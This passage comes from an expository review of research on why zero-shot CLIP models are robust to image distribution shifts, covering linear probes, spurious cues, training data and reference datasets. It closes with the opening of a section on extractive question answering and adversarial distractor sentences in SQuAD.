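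CLIP scores each class with a weighted sum of the numbers that represent the image, using the numbers that represent the class's text as weights. Zero-shot CLIP is therefore a linear classifier on top of the image encoder, like a linear probe, except that its weights come from text instead of labelled images. The best CLIP model reached 76.2% accuracy on ImageNet this way, matching the original ResNet-50, a standard image network trained on ImageNet's 1.28 million labelled examples.

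### Accuracy on seven other sources of images

Radford and colleagues tested CLIP on seven natural distribution shifts that Taori and colleagues had studied. ImageNetV2 closely follows ImageNet's collection procedure. ImageNet Sketch contains sketches, and ImageNet-R contains renditions such as paintings and sculptures. ObjectNet contains photographs of objects with varied rotations, backgrounds and viewpoints. ImageNet-A contains natural photographs that a ResNet-50 had misclassified. Youtube-BB and ImageNet-Vid contain video frames.

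Models trained on ImageNet do much worse on these images than on ImageNet. One of them, ResNet-101, made five times as many mistakes. All the zero-shot CLIP models had much higher effective robustness, meaning accuracy on new data beyond what their ImageNet accuracy predicts. They reduced the gap between accuracy on ImageNet and accuracy on these images by up to 75%. If a standard model lost 40 points on these images, a 75% reduction would mean losing 10.

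The table gives percentage accuracies on the five shifts that use still images. The CLIP figures are listed in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models* (Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues, 2021), and the ResNet-101 figures are from *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (Wang, Jia and colleagues, 2024).

| Test set | ResNet-101 trained on ImageNet | Zero-shot CLIP | CLIP with a linear probe trained on ImageNet |
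|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.2 | 76.2 | 85.4 |
| ImageNetV2 | 64.3 | 70.1 | 75.9 |
| ImageNet-R | 37.7 | 88.9 | 84.2 |
| ObjectNet | 32.6 | 70.0 | 66.2 |
| ImageNet Sketch | 25.2 | 60.2 | 57.4 |
| ImageNet-A | 2.7 | 77.2 | 75.3 |
| Average of the five shifts | 32.5 | 73.3 | 71.8 |

ResNet-101 and zero-shot CLIP have the same ImageNet accuracy, so we can compare their shifted accuracies directly. CLIP's average is higher by about 41 points. ImageNet-A exaggerates this a little, because its makers chose pictures that a close relative of ResNet-101 had got wrong. Without it, the averages are 40.0% and 72.3%. The advantage also varies a lot, from 51 points on ImageNet-R to only 6 on ImageNetV2, the set most like ImageNet. (CLIP can score higher on ImageNet-R than on ImageNet itself partly because ImageNet-R has only 200 classes to choose from.)

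Part of CLIP's improvement on the seven shifts comes from its flexible class names, not from avoiding spurious features. Some of the datasets have different classes from ImageNet, so the predictions of a model with 1,000 fixed outputs have to be mapped to the new classes. Youtube-BB, for example, has a class for people, which ImageNet lacks, so the usual workaround is to count a prediction of "baseball player", "bridegroom" or "scuba diver" as "person". CLIP can use "person" as a class name directly. Writing a new set of class names for each dataset raised CLIP's average effective robustness by 5 points, mostly through large gains on a few datasets. It also raised accuracy by 2.3 points on ObjectNet, whose classes mostly overlap with ImageNet's. It can't explain CLIP's large advantages on ImageNet-R and ImageNet Sketch, which use ImageNet's own classes.

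CLIP and ResNet-101 also differ in architecture, amount of training data, and whether they were trained on captions. Any of these differences could account for the rest of the gap.

### The same model with ImageNet's labels

Radford and colleagues therefore ran a second comparison within CLIP, between the zero-shot classifier and a linear probe trained on ImageNet's labelled training set. Both use the same image encoder, so they differ only in where their classifier weights come from.

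The probe raised ImageNet accuracy by 9.2 points to 85.4%, which Radford and colleagues equate to about three years of progress. Average accuracy on the shifted data fell slightly. Accuracy fell by 1.9 points on ImageNet-A, 2.8 on the sketches, 3.8 on ObjectNet and 4.7 on ImageNet-R, and did not change significantly on the two video datasets. The only clear gain was on ImageNetV2, where accuracy rose by 5.8 points.

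The probe made 39% fewer errors than the zero-shot classifier on ImageNet and 19% fewer on ImageNetV2, but 42% more on ImageNet-R. We should expect this if most of what a model learns from labels holds only for images collected in the same way. With 85.4% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 76.2% for the zero-shot classifier, the probe should have done much better on new data, but it did slightly worse. CLIP's advantage in effective robustness almost disappeared, leaving the probe at a level similar to the best earlier ImageNet models.

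This is much better evidence about labels than the comparison with ResNet-101, because the pretraining data and image features are identical. But it doesn't show what the probe learned. The probe may have learned that water in the background means "otter". It may also have learned where ImageNet's annotators drew the line between similar classes, which would help on ImageNet and ImageNetV2 without any background cue. Learning those distinctions alone would not obviously make the probe worse at recognising sketches, so I suspect spurious features have some role, but the accuracies aren't enough to confirm it.

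Radford and colleagues cautioned that CLIP's results do not necessarily mean that supervised training on ImageNet causes the usual robustness gap, since a large and varied pretraining dataset, or learning from language, might make a model robust whether or not it is fine-tuned. They also could not say confidently whether the probe's gain came mainly from exploiting spurious correlations, whether the pattern was specific to CLIP, ImageNet and these shifts, or whether it would also appear after fine-tuning the whole network.

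Wortsman and colleagues soon found that fine-tuning all of CLIP's image encoder also lowered its effective robustness, and noted similar losses in BASIC, another model trained on images and text. As a remedy, they proposed averaging the weights of the zero-shot and fine-tuned models. It remained unclear whether training on the labels lowered robustness by teaching the models spurious features.

### From 0 to 128 examples per class

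If labels reduce robustness, training on more of them should reduce it further. Radford and colleagues tested this by training linear probes on 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 128 ImageNet examples per class, and on the full training set. All the few-shot probes had higher effective robustness than earlier ImageNet models, but this advantage shrank as the number of examples and the ImageNet accuracy rose. Most of it was gone when the probe was trained on the full set.

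The most informative comparison is at 16 examples per class, where the probe matched the zero-shot classifier's ImageNet accuracy but was notably less robust. Higher ImageNet accuracy can't explain this difference in robustness, so the source of the weights must matter in itself.

"Few-shot" is a slightly misleading name here because 16 examples for each of 1,000 classes add up to 16,000 labelled photographs, which is plenty to reveal a common cue such as the water around otters. Radford and colleagues also note that an image usually contains many visual concepts, and its label doesn't identify which one is meant. The words "a photo of an otter" specify the concept directly.

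Using fewer ImageNet examples raised the probes' effective robustness but lowered their accuracy on the shifted data. Singh, Sarangmath and colleagues later tested a smaller CLIP model in *Benchmarking Low-Shot Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (2023). They trained classifiers on its frozen features with 1, 5 and about 13 ImageNet images per class. Averaged over the three training sizes, accuracy was 50.8% on ImageNet and 27.5% on five natural shifts. The zero-shot classifier scored 67.9% and 57.4%, so it beat the few-shot average even on ImageNet.

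This is partly because the probes discard the class names and learn the classes only from the example pictures, so one example per class replaces everything CLIP knew about the words. People learn differently. When Radford and colleagues asked five people to identify 37 breeds of cat and dog, their average accuracy rose from 54% with no example pictures to 76% with one per breed, and nearly all the improvement was on images they had been unsure about.

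Radford and colleagues tried to combine labelled examples with descriptions by penalising a probe for moving away from the zero-shot weights. When they tuned the penalty, the best setting was often so strong that the probe was the same as the zero-shot classifier. The 2021 series is therefore more informative about replacing a description with labelled examples than about using both together.

### Tests with known spurious cues

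Two later studies looked at spurious cues directly. Wang, Moayeri and colleagues (2022), in *Spuriosity Rankings*, first identified the cues that ImageNet classifiers use. They used a network trained to resist small deliberate changes to its input, because the internal features of such networks are easier for people to interpret. For each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, they selected the five features that contributed most to the network's decision. Human annotators then looked at the images that activated each feature most strongly, with the relevant regions highlighted, and judged whether the feature was part of the object or spurious.

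Of the 5,000 combinations of class and feature, 630 were spurious, across 357 classes. Water, for example, was spurious for otters. Whether a feature is spurious depends on the class, so a feature that responds to flowers was legitimate for "daisy" but spurious for "monarch butterfly".

They then gave each image a score for how strongly it showed its class's spurious features:

spuriosity(x) = average over the class's spurious features i of (rᵢ(x) − μᵢ) / σᵢ

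Here rᵢ(x) is how strongly image x activates feature i, and μᵢ and σᵢ are the mean and standard deviation of that activation over the class. An otter in a river would score high and one on land low. The "spurious gap" is a model's accuracy on the 10 highest-scoring validation images in each class minus its accuracy on the 10 lowest-scoring ones.

All 89 models in the study had 10 to 30% lower accuracy when the spurious cues were absent. To compare the models, Wang, Moayeri and colleagues fitted a line predicting accuracy on the low-scoring images from accuracy on the high-scoring ones. Zero-shot CLIP models did much better on the low-scoring images than the line predicted. This advantage was much smaller for CLIP models that used the same frozen encoder with a linear classifier trained on ImageNet.

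These results resolve part of the question that Radford and colleagues left open. All the test images come from ImageNet, so their style, source and class names stay the same. They differ mainly in whether they contain a cue that ImageNet classifiers use, and training CLIP on ImageNet's labels made it depend more on such cues.

The measure has weaknesses. An otter on land may be harder to recognise for other reasons, such as an unusual pose. A spurious feature can also belong to another class. Models did 54.2% worse on "car wheel" images that prominently showed a car, presumably because they answered with a type of car. The gap was reversed in this way in 15.7% of the classes. More importantly for this comparison, the researchers found their cues by examining a network trained on ImageNet. They would have missed any cue that CLIP had learned from captions and that ImageNet classifiers don't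 use, so the test probably understates zero-shot CLIP's reliance on spurious features.

The class-by-class gaps were similar across models, with an average correlation of 0.69 between any two models. Zero-shot CLIP models had the lowest correlations with the others. Wang, Moayeri and colleagues conclude that a model's training data matters far more than its training method. In five models, they also retrained just the final classifier on the 100 training images per class with the weakest spurious cues. This reduced the gap to below 5% and lowered overall accuracy by 1 to 3%, while retraining on 100 random images per class did not close the gap. Training on labelled images therefore need not increase reliance on a cue if the images lack it.

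Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025) addressed some of this bias in *From What to How* by searching for spurious cues inside CLIP. They used a sparse autoencoder, an extra network that rewrites CLIP's representation of an image as a combination of at most 64 of 30,000 components. Many components are hard to interpret, but others correspond to recognisable concepts. To estimate how much each component contributed to the match between an image and a class name, the researchers multiplied the component's activation by the rate at which the match changes with that activation.

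For every ImageNet class, researchers measured how much each component normally contributes on pictures of that class. They then looked at pictures of other things that CLIP matched strongly to the class name, and flagged any component whose contribution was more than three standard deviations above normal. They checked the flagged cases by hand and found 76 failures involving words with several meanings, 78 involving compound nouns such as "Egyptian cat", 21 involving visible text in the image and 57 involving spurious visual correlations.

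A test built from these cases measures how often a classifier scores a real member of a class above a misleading picture. Zero-shot CLIP did better than linear classifiers trained on the same image representations when the misleading pictures contained a spurious visual cue, but much worse when the problem was an ambiguous word or text in the image. The result for ambiguous words makes sense because a classifier trained on pictures of construction cranes doesn't rely on the word "crane," which can also mean a bird.

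The spurious cues included 50 that earlier researchers had found in ImageNet. A classifier trained on labelled images is especially likely to have learned those, so the result supports the claim that zero-shot models avoid a dataset's own quirks, but it does not show that they rely on fewer spurious features overall. Longer class descriptions made CLIP better at ambiguous words but had almost no effect on spurious visual cues. In *Attributes Should Come from Images, Not Class Names* (2026), a small zero-shot CLIP model's accuracy on fruit fell from 81.0% to 51.3% when the fruit had unusual colours.

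Dreyer and colleagues also found that a classifier trained on labelled medical images relied partly on colour. The linear classifier distinguished melanoma from other skin lesions using features from a version of CLIP adapted to such images. Two of the most influential components for the "not melanoma" answer responded to a red or pink hue. When the researchers made the test images redder, accuracy on melanomas fell from 80.5% to 59.9%, while accuracy on other lesions rose from 68.1% to 82.8%. In a clinic, such a classifier could miss cancers because of the colour of the picture. The researchers then trained another classifier on representations to which they had randomly added or subtracted the red-hue signal. Its accuracy on melanomas fell by only 5.1 points on the redder images, instead of 20.6. The experiment had no zero-shot comparison, so it doesn't show whether a description in words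 would have avoided the problem.

### Tasks and shifts without the advantage

Most of this evidence comes from ImageNet and datasets built around its classes. Singh and colleagues also tested two specialised tasks, iWildCam and Camelyon. iWildCam contains photographs of 182 animal species taken by automatic cameras in the wild, and its shifted test images come from cameras in new places. Camelyon contains microscope images of tissue that may include a tumour, and its shifted test images come from a different hospital.

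On iWildCam, zero-shot CLIP scored 9.7% on the original cameras and 16.8% on the new ones. Classifiers trained on CLIP's features with small labelled samples averaged 23.8% and 19.1%. On Camelyon, which has only two classes, zero-shot CLIP was close to chance, at 50.5% and 51.6%, while the trained classifiers averaged 84.9% and 77.3%. DINO, a model trained on ImageNet images without labels, did better than CLIP on both tasks with a classifier trained on the small samples.

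Zero-shot CLIP had an effective robustness of 8.5 points on iWildCam, but only because its accuracy on the original cameras was so low that the trend line predicted even lower accuracy on the new ones.

In these cases a description can't replace the labels, so the argument for using zero examples fails. CLIP can't apply the phrase "tumour tissue" if its training hasn't taught it what tumour tissue looks like under a microscope. Radford and colleagues had found in 2021 that CLIP also did poorly at classifying satellite pictures, counting objects and detecting tumours in lymph nodes. It got only 88% on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, which was worse than a simple linear classifier trained on the raw pixels. CLIP's training data contained almost no images like those digits.

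Wang, Jia and colleagues compared six CLIP models with ImageNet-trained networks on a wider range of shifts. They confirmed that CLIP had higher effective robustness on the seven natural shifts, but its advantage in accuracy was less consistent against a strong comparison model. One CLIP model scored 66.9% on ImageNet, while a network with the same type of image encoder, trained on ImageNet's labels, scored 84.2%. The CLIP model scored much higher on ImageNet-R (77.8% against 50.9%), and also scored higher on ImageNet Sketch and ObjectNet. It scored slightly lower on ImageNet-A and the two video datasets, and 12 points lower on ImageNetV2.

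On synthetic shifts, such as added noise and blur, CLIP had no better effective robustness than the standard models and was less accurate. Its accuracy averaged 11.8% lower across these shifts and deliberate attacks on the images. I don't think this is strong evidence against the idea that zero-shot models avoid a dataset's spurious features. Adding noise to a picture of an otter in a river leaves the river visible, so a model that relies on the water can still do so. The results do show that CLIP's robustness is not a general ability to cope with unfamiliar images.

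One of the attacks exploits a spurious feature that CLIP itself relies on. Wang, Jia and colleagues wrote the name of a wrong class several times on each ImageNet picture. The standard network in the comparison above still classified 80.1% of the pictures correctly, but the CLIP model classified only 45.6% correctly. Because CLIP had learned to connect images with words, it responded to the writing as well as to the object.

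They also suspected that CLIP did well on natural shifts partly because it had trained on similar pictures. CLIP's full training data is not public, so they used YFCC100M, a photo collection that supplied part of it. When they removed test images that closely resembled photos in YFCC100M, CLIP's accuracy fell on ImageNetV2 but rose on a set of artificially stylised images. In a similar check in 2021, Radford and colleagues found that overlap with the training data rarely changed a dataset's overall accuracy by more than 0.1 points.

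## What explains the zero-shot advantage in images?

Zero-shot CLIP lost much less accuracy than ImageNet-trained models when the source of the pictures changed. One possible reason is that it was not trained on ImageNet's labels. Another is that it learned from a far broader collection of images. The measure may also favour models trained on other data, because effective robustness is usually measured against ImageNet accuracy. Researchers later ran experiments to try to separate these explanations.

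### The same pictures with captions and with labels

Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, considered five possible causes of CLIP's robustness: the size of its training set, the kinds of images in it, training on captions, text prompts at test time, and the contrastive loss. Size was the easiest to rule out because Taori and colleagues had already found that training on random subsets of a dataset lowers a model's accuracy but leaves the model on the same trend line.

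To separate the effect of captions from that of images, Fang and colleagues needed pictures with both captions and labels. Many ImageNet pictures came from Flickr, so the team built ImageNet-Captions by recovering the original titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 of them. A picture labelled "payphone", for example, has the title "A Phone Call at Night". The team then trained CLIP models on the pictures and captions, and ordinary classifiers on the same pictures and their labels.

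Both kinds of model fell on roughly the same trend line, far below OpenAI's CLIP models. Models that started from the text encoder of OpenAI's CLIP, trained on 400 million image-text pairs, were more accurate but had no greater effective robustness.

The caption-trained models were also trained without ImageNet's labels but were no more robust, which counts against the idea that CLIP is robust because it didn't use those labels. The experiment is imperfect because the text for 94% of the images contains the name of the class. But this may also explain the result, since the choice of pictures can create a spurious feature just as the labels can. If most ImageNet photographs of otters show water and their captions say "otter", a model can link water with otters without seeing a label.

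Fang and colleagues also tried the reverse, training on labels but with images from outside ImageNet. They used YFCC-15M, a set of about 15 million captioned Flickr images. They first trained a network on the images alone, teaching it to match differently altered copies of the same picture. They then searched the captions for ImageNet class names, used the matches to label 1.7 million images, and fine-tuned the network on those images as an ordinary classifier.

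This classifier scored 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on the shifted test sets, while a CLIP model trained on all of YFCC-15M scored 37.9% and 19.9%. Their effective robustness was similar, so a model trained on labels can be about as robust as CLIP if its images come from the same source.

The remaining two possible causes, prompts and contrastive training, also had little effect. Fang and colleagues ran over a hundred tests with different prompts, including some padded with random words. A few prompts raised effective robustness, but only by lowering accuracy, and mixing the model's answers with random guesses did the same. Models trained with several contrastive methods on ImageNet's images, without text, had little or no effective robustness. Fang and colleagues concluded that the training distribution accounts for almost all of CLIP's robustness. In their view, captions help mainly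 because they let developers train on varied images without paying annotators to assign each one to a class.

Feuer, Joshi and colleagues (2023) reached a similar conclusion in *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget*. In their controlled comparisons, training on captions never gave an advantage in robustness. They built JANuS, a collection of labelled and captioned images covering 100 ImageNet classes. An ordinary ResNet-50 trained on 2.4 million labelled images was about as accurate on shifted data as a CLIP model with a ResNet-50 image encoder trained on 400 million image-text pairs.

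Adding images from other sources made the ResNet-50 much more accurate on shifted test sets. With about 120,000 ImageNet pictures, it averaged 42% on four of these sets. Adding a similar number from another collection, OpenImages, raised this to 51%, and the 2.4 million images from all sources raised it to 70%. Accuracy on the ordinary test images rose only from 87% to 93%. But the amount and variety of the data increased together, so these figures don't show how much each contributed. The ResNet-50 also has an advantage in the comparison with CLIP, because its training images were chosen for the 100 classes in the test.

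Feuer and colleagues disagree with the view that data explains nearly everything. VOLO, a modern architecture, scored 55% on sketches, while the older VGG-16 scored 25%, though both were trained only on ImageNet. These scores measure raw accuracy, not effective robustness, so some of the gap may come from VOLO being a better classifier in general.

### Do captions help at all?

Some researchers think that Fang and colleagues dismissed the role of language too quickly. In *Understanding the Robustness of Multi-modal Contrastive Learning to Distribution Shift*, Xue, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) argue mathematically that contrastive training on detailed captions can reduce reliance on spurious features. In one of their simplified settings, each image has a core feature, such as the look of a cow, and a spurious feature, such as grass. The core feature has a mean of +1 for cows and −1 for the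 other class, with variance σ². The spurious feature is close to +1 or −1, and its sign matches the class in a fraction p of the training images.

Suppose the captions describe both features accurately, and the prompt "cow" describes a typical cow with no particular background. The model's preference for "cow" over the other class is then approximately proportional to

(1 + σ²) × core feature + (2p − 1) × spurious feature

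so it answers "cow" when this sum is positive. The core feature gets a large weight because it varies a lot, and matching images with captions requires the model to keep track of that variation. With σ² = 1 and p = 0.95, the weights are 2 and 0.9. The model recognises a cow without grass if the core feature is above 0.45, which happens 71% of the time if the feature is normally distributed. A classifier that fits the training labels as well as possible needs a value above about 1.47, so it recognises only 32% of these cows.

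Much of this benefit disappears if the model's representation of the word "cow" already includes grass. Xue and colleagues also show that captions give no benefit when they merely repeat the label. Fang and colleagues likewise found that a CLIP model trained on ImageNet with captions of the form "a photo of a [class]" behaved like an ordinary classifier. The two groups may disagree less than they seem to. Fang and colleagues showed that Flickr titles and tags don't help, but these often describe little of what is in a picture, which leaves open whether detailed captions would help.

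More recent evidence suggests that language has some effect. In *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025) trained CLIP models and ordinary classifiers on comparable mixtures of photographs, sketches, clip art and other styles. Both became more robust as the mixture became more varied, but CLIP consistently did better. The researchers suggest that richer captions may explain the difference.

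*Beyond Accuracy* (2025) compared many existing models and found that 14 of the 15 with the highest OOD accuracy were vision-language models. The best of these reached 87%, compared with 79% for the best model trained on a large image collection without text or labels. The paper suggests that language contributes to this advantage, not just the amount of data. But the ranking uses raw accuracy, and the models differ in many other ways, so this is weaker evidence than a controlled experiment.

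### Had CLIP already seen similar pictures?

A broad dataset could make a model robust by teaching it general features or by including pictures like those in the test. The second explanation is plausible for sketches. In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) searched LAION-400M, a public collection of image-text pairs from the web, for near-duplicates of ImageNet Sketch pictures. They found near-duplicates for 3.1% of the sketches, compared with 0.04% in ImageNet's training set. A CLIP model trained on LAION correctly classified about 69% of the duplicated sketches, but only 35% of those without a similar training picture.

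To measure how much close copies of the test sketches contributed to CLIP's advantage, researchers found the ImageNet training picture most similar to each sketch and removed every LAION picture that was more similar. They then trained a new CLIP model on the remaining pictures and ImageNet's training images. Removing 8.3 million pictures lowered accuracy on the sketches only from 50.2% to 44.8%, while an ordinary ImageNet model with the same ImageNet accuracy would score about 14%. Close copies therefore explain only a small part of CLIP's advantage.

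This test left many other drawings in the training set, however. If the test included a sketch of a dog, the researchers removed similar sketches of dogs but kept sketches of most other things. The first author and a partly different team returned to the problem a year later. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, trained classifiers to distinguish photographs from renditions, such as drawings and paintings. At least 6.4% of the pictures in one of the earlier pruned datasets turned out to be renditions. They then trained CLIP models on 57 million image-text pairs with different mixtures of the two and tested them on cleaned versions of the usual test sets:

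| Training images | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Photographs, with 16 million replaced by renditions | 38.6% | 42.1% |
| Random sample of LAION | 37.0% | 39.6% |

CLIP lost more than half of its accuracy on renditions, such as drawings, when it was trained without them. Its effective robustness on ImageNet Sketch and ImageNet-R also fell sharply. But on ImageNetV2, ImageNet-A and ObjectNet, which mostly contain photographs, the model trained only on photographs was as robust as one trained on ordinary LAION data. Familiarity with renditions can therefore explain much of the zero-shot advantage on them, where CLIP had some of its largest gains, but it cannot explain the advantage on photographs.

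Training on some image styles can also help a model classify others. When Kempf and colleagues trained CLIP almost entirely on photographs, it classified 19.5% of their test sketches correctly. Adding clip art, paintings and other styles, but no sketches, raised this to 30.1%. Adding sketches as well, including ones of the tested classes, raised it to 44.3%. About two fifths of the total improvement required no training on sketches. Paintings and clip art may provide counterexamples to cues such as realistic texture, which predict a class well in photographs but are missing from drawings.

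This kind of transfer has limits. A model trained on several styles correctly classified about half of the very simple line drawings from classes it had seen drawn that way, but only 1.7% of those from other classes. Kempf and colleagues found that the model's internal features for these drawings overlapped less with its features for other styles.

### Signs of robustness inside CLIP

Researchers have also looked for differences between the internal features of robust and less robust models. Crabbé, Rodríguez and colleagues (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP*, studied the list of numbers with which a model represents an image. In many robust CLIP models, a few of these numbers were far larger than the rest. They measured this with the kurtosis of the list:

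kurtosis = average over all numbers hᵢ in the list of ((hᵢ − μ) / σ)⁴

where μ and σ are the list's mean and standard deviation. Numbers from a normal distribution have a kurtosis of about 3, and a few extreme values push it much higher.

Most of the robust zero-shot CLIP models had a kurtosis well above 3. Fine-tuning the models on ImageNet lowered it, and it was close to 3 in ordinary ImageNet classifiers and in the CLIP models trained on ImageNet-Captions. When the researchers gradually blended the weights of a zero-shot model with those of its fine-tuned version, kurtosis closely followed effective robustness.

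This could help identify robust models whose training data is secret, but it doesn't explain their robustness. The extreme values might help a model recognise objects in unfamiliar pictures, or they might just be a by-product of training on web data. Crabbé and colleagues also tested whether robust models represent more distinct concepts. Zero-shot CLIP models represented many, but so did the non-robust models trained on ImageNet-Captions. Training on language may give a model a richer set of concepts without making it more robust to these shifts.

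### Changing the reference dataset

All these measurements of effective robustness use ImageNet as the ID test, even for models that never trained on it. To see what happens when the ID test changes, Shi and colleagues compared 36 models trained on ImageNet with 13 CLIP models trained on YFCC-15M, using ImageNetV2 as the OOD test. They made a second ID test for YFCC by matching its captions with ImageNet class names and setting aside some of the matched images.

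The YFCC models generally looked more robust when ImageNet was the ID test, and the ImageNet models did when YFCC was the ID test. Models usually scored lower on an ID test that didn't match their training data. A lower ID score leads to a lower predicted OOD score, which is easier to exceed.

Shi and colleagues therefore used both ID tests to make the prediction:

predicted OOD accuracy = expit(w₁ · logit(ImageNet accuracy) + w₂ · logit(YFCC accuracy) + b)

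Effective robustness is again the actual OOD accuracy minus the predicted accuracy. The weights w₁ and w₂ and the constant b come from fitting the formula to all the models, including some trained on mixtures of the two datasets.

An invented example shows how this removes the contradiction. Suppose that w₁ = w₂ = 0.5 and b = −1, and that an ImageNet model scores 80% on the ImageNet test and 50% on the YFCC test, while a YFCC model scores 50% and 80%. The formula predicts an OOD accuracy of 42.4% for both. If both achieve that, neither is more robust. But judged by ImageNet accuracy alone, the YFCC model looks more robust, because it reached the same OOD accuracy with an ID accuracy of 50% instead of 80%. The ImageNet model looks more robust for the same reason when both are judged by YFCC accuracy alone.

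Shi and colleagues found something close to this in practice. They did the same with CLIP models trained on 15 million pairs from LAION, using an ID test made from LAION. The table shows the average effective robustness of the CLIP models, in percentage points:

| OOD test set | YFCC models, ImageNet as only ID test | YFCC models, both ID tests | LAION models, ImageNet as only ID test | LAION models, both ID tests |
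|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 1.69 | −0.16 | 1.42 | −0.03 |
| ImageNet-R | 3.44 | 1.07 | 9.48 | −0.65 |
| ImageNet Sketch | 1.90 | 0.89 | 8.71 | −1.10 |
| ObjectNet | 3.32 | 1.27 | 4.24 | 1.77 |
| Average | 2.59 | 0.77 | 5.96 | 0.00 |

The average gain disappeared for the LAION models and fell by 70% for the YFCC models. The second ID test also made the predictions much more accurate. In the comparison between ImageNet and LAION models, the formula explained 98% of the variation in ImageNet-R accuracy, up from 22%.

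A formula with two ID tests will always fit at least as well as one with a single test, and the second test partly reveals which dataset a model trained on. The two-test formula could therefore hide a real difference in robustness between the two groups. Its good fit for models trained on mixtures makes this less of a worry, and so does a check on CLIP models that Shi and colleagues had not used to fit it. Among the CLIP models in that check, those trained on LAION had an average effective robustness of 22.6 points with one ID test and 1.3 with two. The second test didn't remove every advantage, since these models still had a gain of 7.5 points on ImageNet-R.

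The method also requires researchers to know what data each model was trained on. OpenAI has not released CLIP's training data, so researchers can't directly apply the method to the models behind the 2021 results. The method assumes, too, that the two ID datasets are fairly similar compared with the OOD tests.

The OOD tests also may not be OOD for models trained on web data. LAION contains many drawings, so a test made from LAION probably does too. Adjusting for accuracy on that test may then also adjust for familiarity with drawings. If so, the ImageNet-R result means that the LAION models are no more robust than their experience with drawings would predict. They may still be much better at classifying drawings, and a user may care only about that.

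Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, found the same problem with artificial distortions. The blur, noise and other effects used in a popular robustness test already appear in LAION, so good results on that test may only reflect familiarity. They created six stranger distortions, such as rebuilding a picture as a mosaic of other pictures, and found that performance varied much more between models on these. The best models still matched or beat the best human participants, so web-trained models can sometimes handle pictures unlike those they trained on. But many of the models had also been fine-tuned on ImageNet, so the results are weak evidence about the benefit of not training on its labels.

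### Consequences for the argument

The reversal Shi and colleagues found fits a modest version of the argument for zero-shot prediction. A model trained on YFCC has little chance to learn ImageNet's peculiarities, so they don't raise its ImageNet accuracy, which understates how well it will do elsewhere. The same applies to a model trained on ImageNet and tested on YFCC. As with the linear probe, these peculiarities may include harmless labelling conventions as well as spurious features.

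The reversal does not support the stronger claim that zero-shot models are more robust in general. If they were, the YFCC models should have kept their advantage when YFCC was the reference, but they lost it.

Using a second ID test also complicates the evidence that training on ImageNet's labels makes CLIP less robust. When Shi and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP models pretrained on LAION, average effective robustness was −1.3 points with ImageNet as the only ID test and +2.0 with both ImageNet and LAION. By the second measure, the labels did no harm. But in the 2021 experiments, the linear probe was less accurate than the zero-shot classifier on sketches, renditions and ObjectNet, and changing the ID tests doesn't affect those accuracies. The two results are compatible if training on ImageNet makes the model better suited to ImageNet but less accurate on web pictures like those it first learned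 from.

The tests with water and otters avoid much of this problem, since they compare images within ImageNet. But a zero-shot model can learn cues from its own training data instead. When Kempf and colleagues added sketches of only some of the test classes to CLIP's training data, it did slightly worse on sketches of the other classes than when it had seen no sketches. They suspected that it had learned to associate sketches with the classes it had seen drawn. Replacing those sketches with ones of unrelated classes raised accuracy from 28.1% to 36.9%, which supports this explanation.

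CLIP also uses colour as a cue. *Attributes Should Come from Images, Not Class Names* reports that a yellow aubergine shifted CLIP's predictions towards yellow things such as lemons. Adding descriptions of visual attributes to the prompts recovered only about 4 of the 30 points of accuracy that CLIP lost on unusually coloured fruit.

Broad pretraining and not training on a dataset's labels probably help in different ways. *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You* (2024) found that pretraining can help a model with unfamiliar inputs but doesn't correct failures caused by biases in the fine-tuning dataset. A model pretrained on many drawings may recognise a sketched otter but still learn to associate otters with water when fine-tuned on a labelled dataset. Zero-shot prediction avoids learning that link from the labels, but doesn't make up for a lack of drawings in the pretraining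 data.

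## What did extractive question answering show?

Question answering was the second large test of the idea, with text instead of photographs and many more ways of using the labels. In extractive question answering, a model receives a passage and a question and must find the answer in the passage. The standard dataset is SQuAD, the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, which has 107,785 questions that people wrote about paragraphs from Wikipedia. In its first version, every answer is a span, an unbroken run of words from the paragraph. Similar datasets exist for news articles, exams, product reviews and other sources, so researchers can train a model on SQuAD and test it on those.

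### Choosing a span or writing an answer

The usual way to fine-tune a model for SQuAD is span prediction. The pretrained model represents each word of the passage as a list of numbers. A new output layer then computes two weighted sums from each list, one scoring the word as the start of the answer and the other scoring it as the end:

score of the span from word i to word j = a · hᵢ + b · hⱼ

Here hᵢ is the list of numbers for word i, and a and b are the weights of the new layer. The model answers with the highest-scoring span. As in other standard fine-tuning, the new layer's weights start out random.

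A generative model instead is prompted with the passage and question and writes an answer word by word. This requires no new layer, so the model can work with no labelled examples, with a few in the prompt, or after prompt-based fine-tuning. But it may add words not in the passage, answer from its training data, or give a longer answer than SQuAD's annotators wanted.

Those extra words matter because the usual measure, F1, compares the words in the model's answer with those in the correct answer. If the correct answer is "John Elway" and the model writes "quarterback John Elway", two of its three words are correct (a precision of 2/3) and it includes both words of the correct answer (a recall of 1). F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which here is 0.8, or 80 on a scale of 0 to 100. Exact match, a stricter measure, gives this answer zero.

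### Cues that point to the answer

Many SQuAD questions share words with the sentence that answers them, so a model can often do well by finding the sentence that most resembles the question and picking a name or number of the right kind. Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, built a challenge set to test whether models do this. They changed key words in each question, invented a fake answer, combined the two into a statement, and had crowd workers correct the grammar. They added the statement to the end of the paragraph.

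One question asks which quarterback was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII, and the paragraph gives the answer as John Elway. After the sentence "Quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV" was added, a leading model of the time changed its answer to Jeff Dean, even though the new sentence doesn't answer the question.

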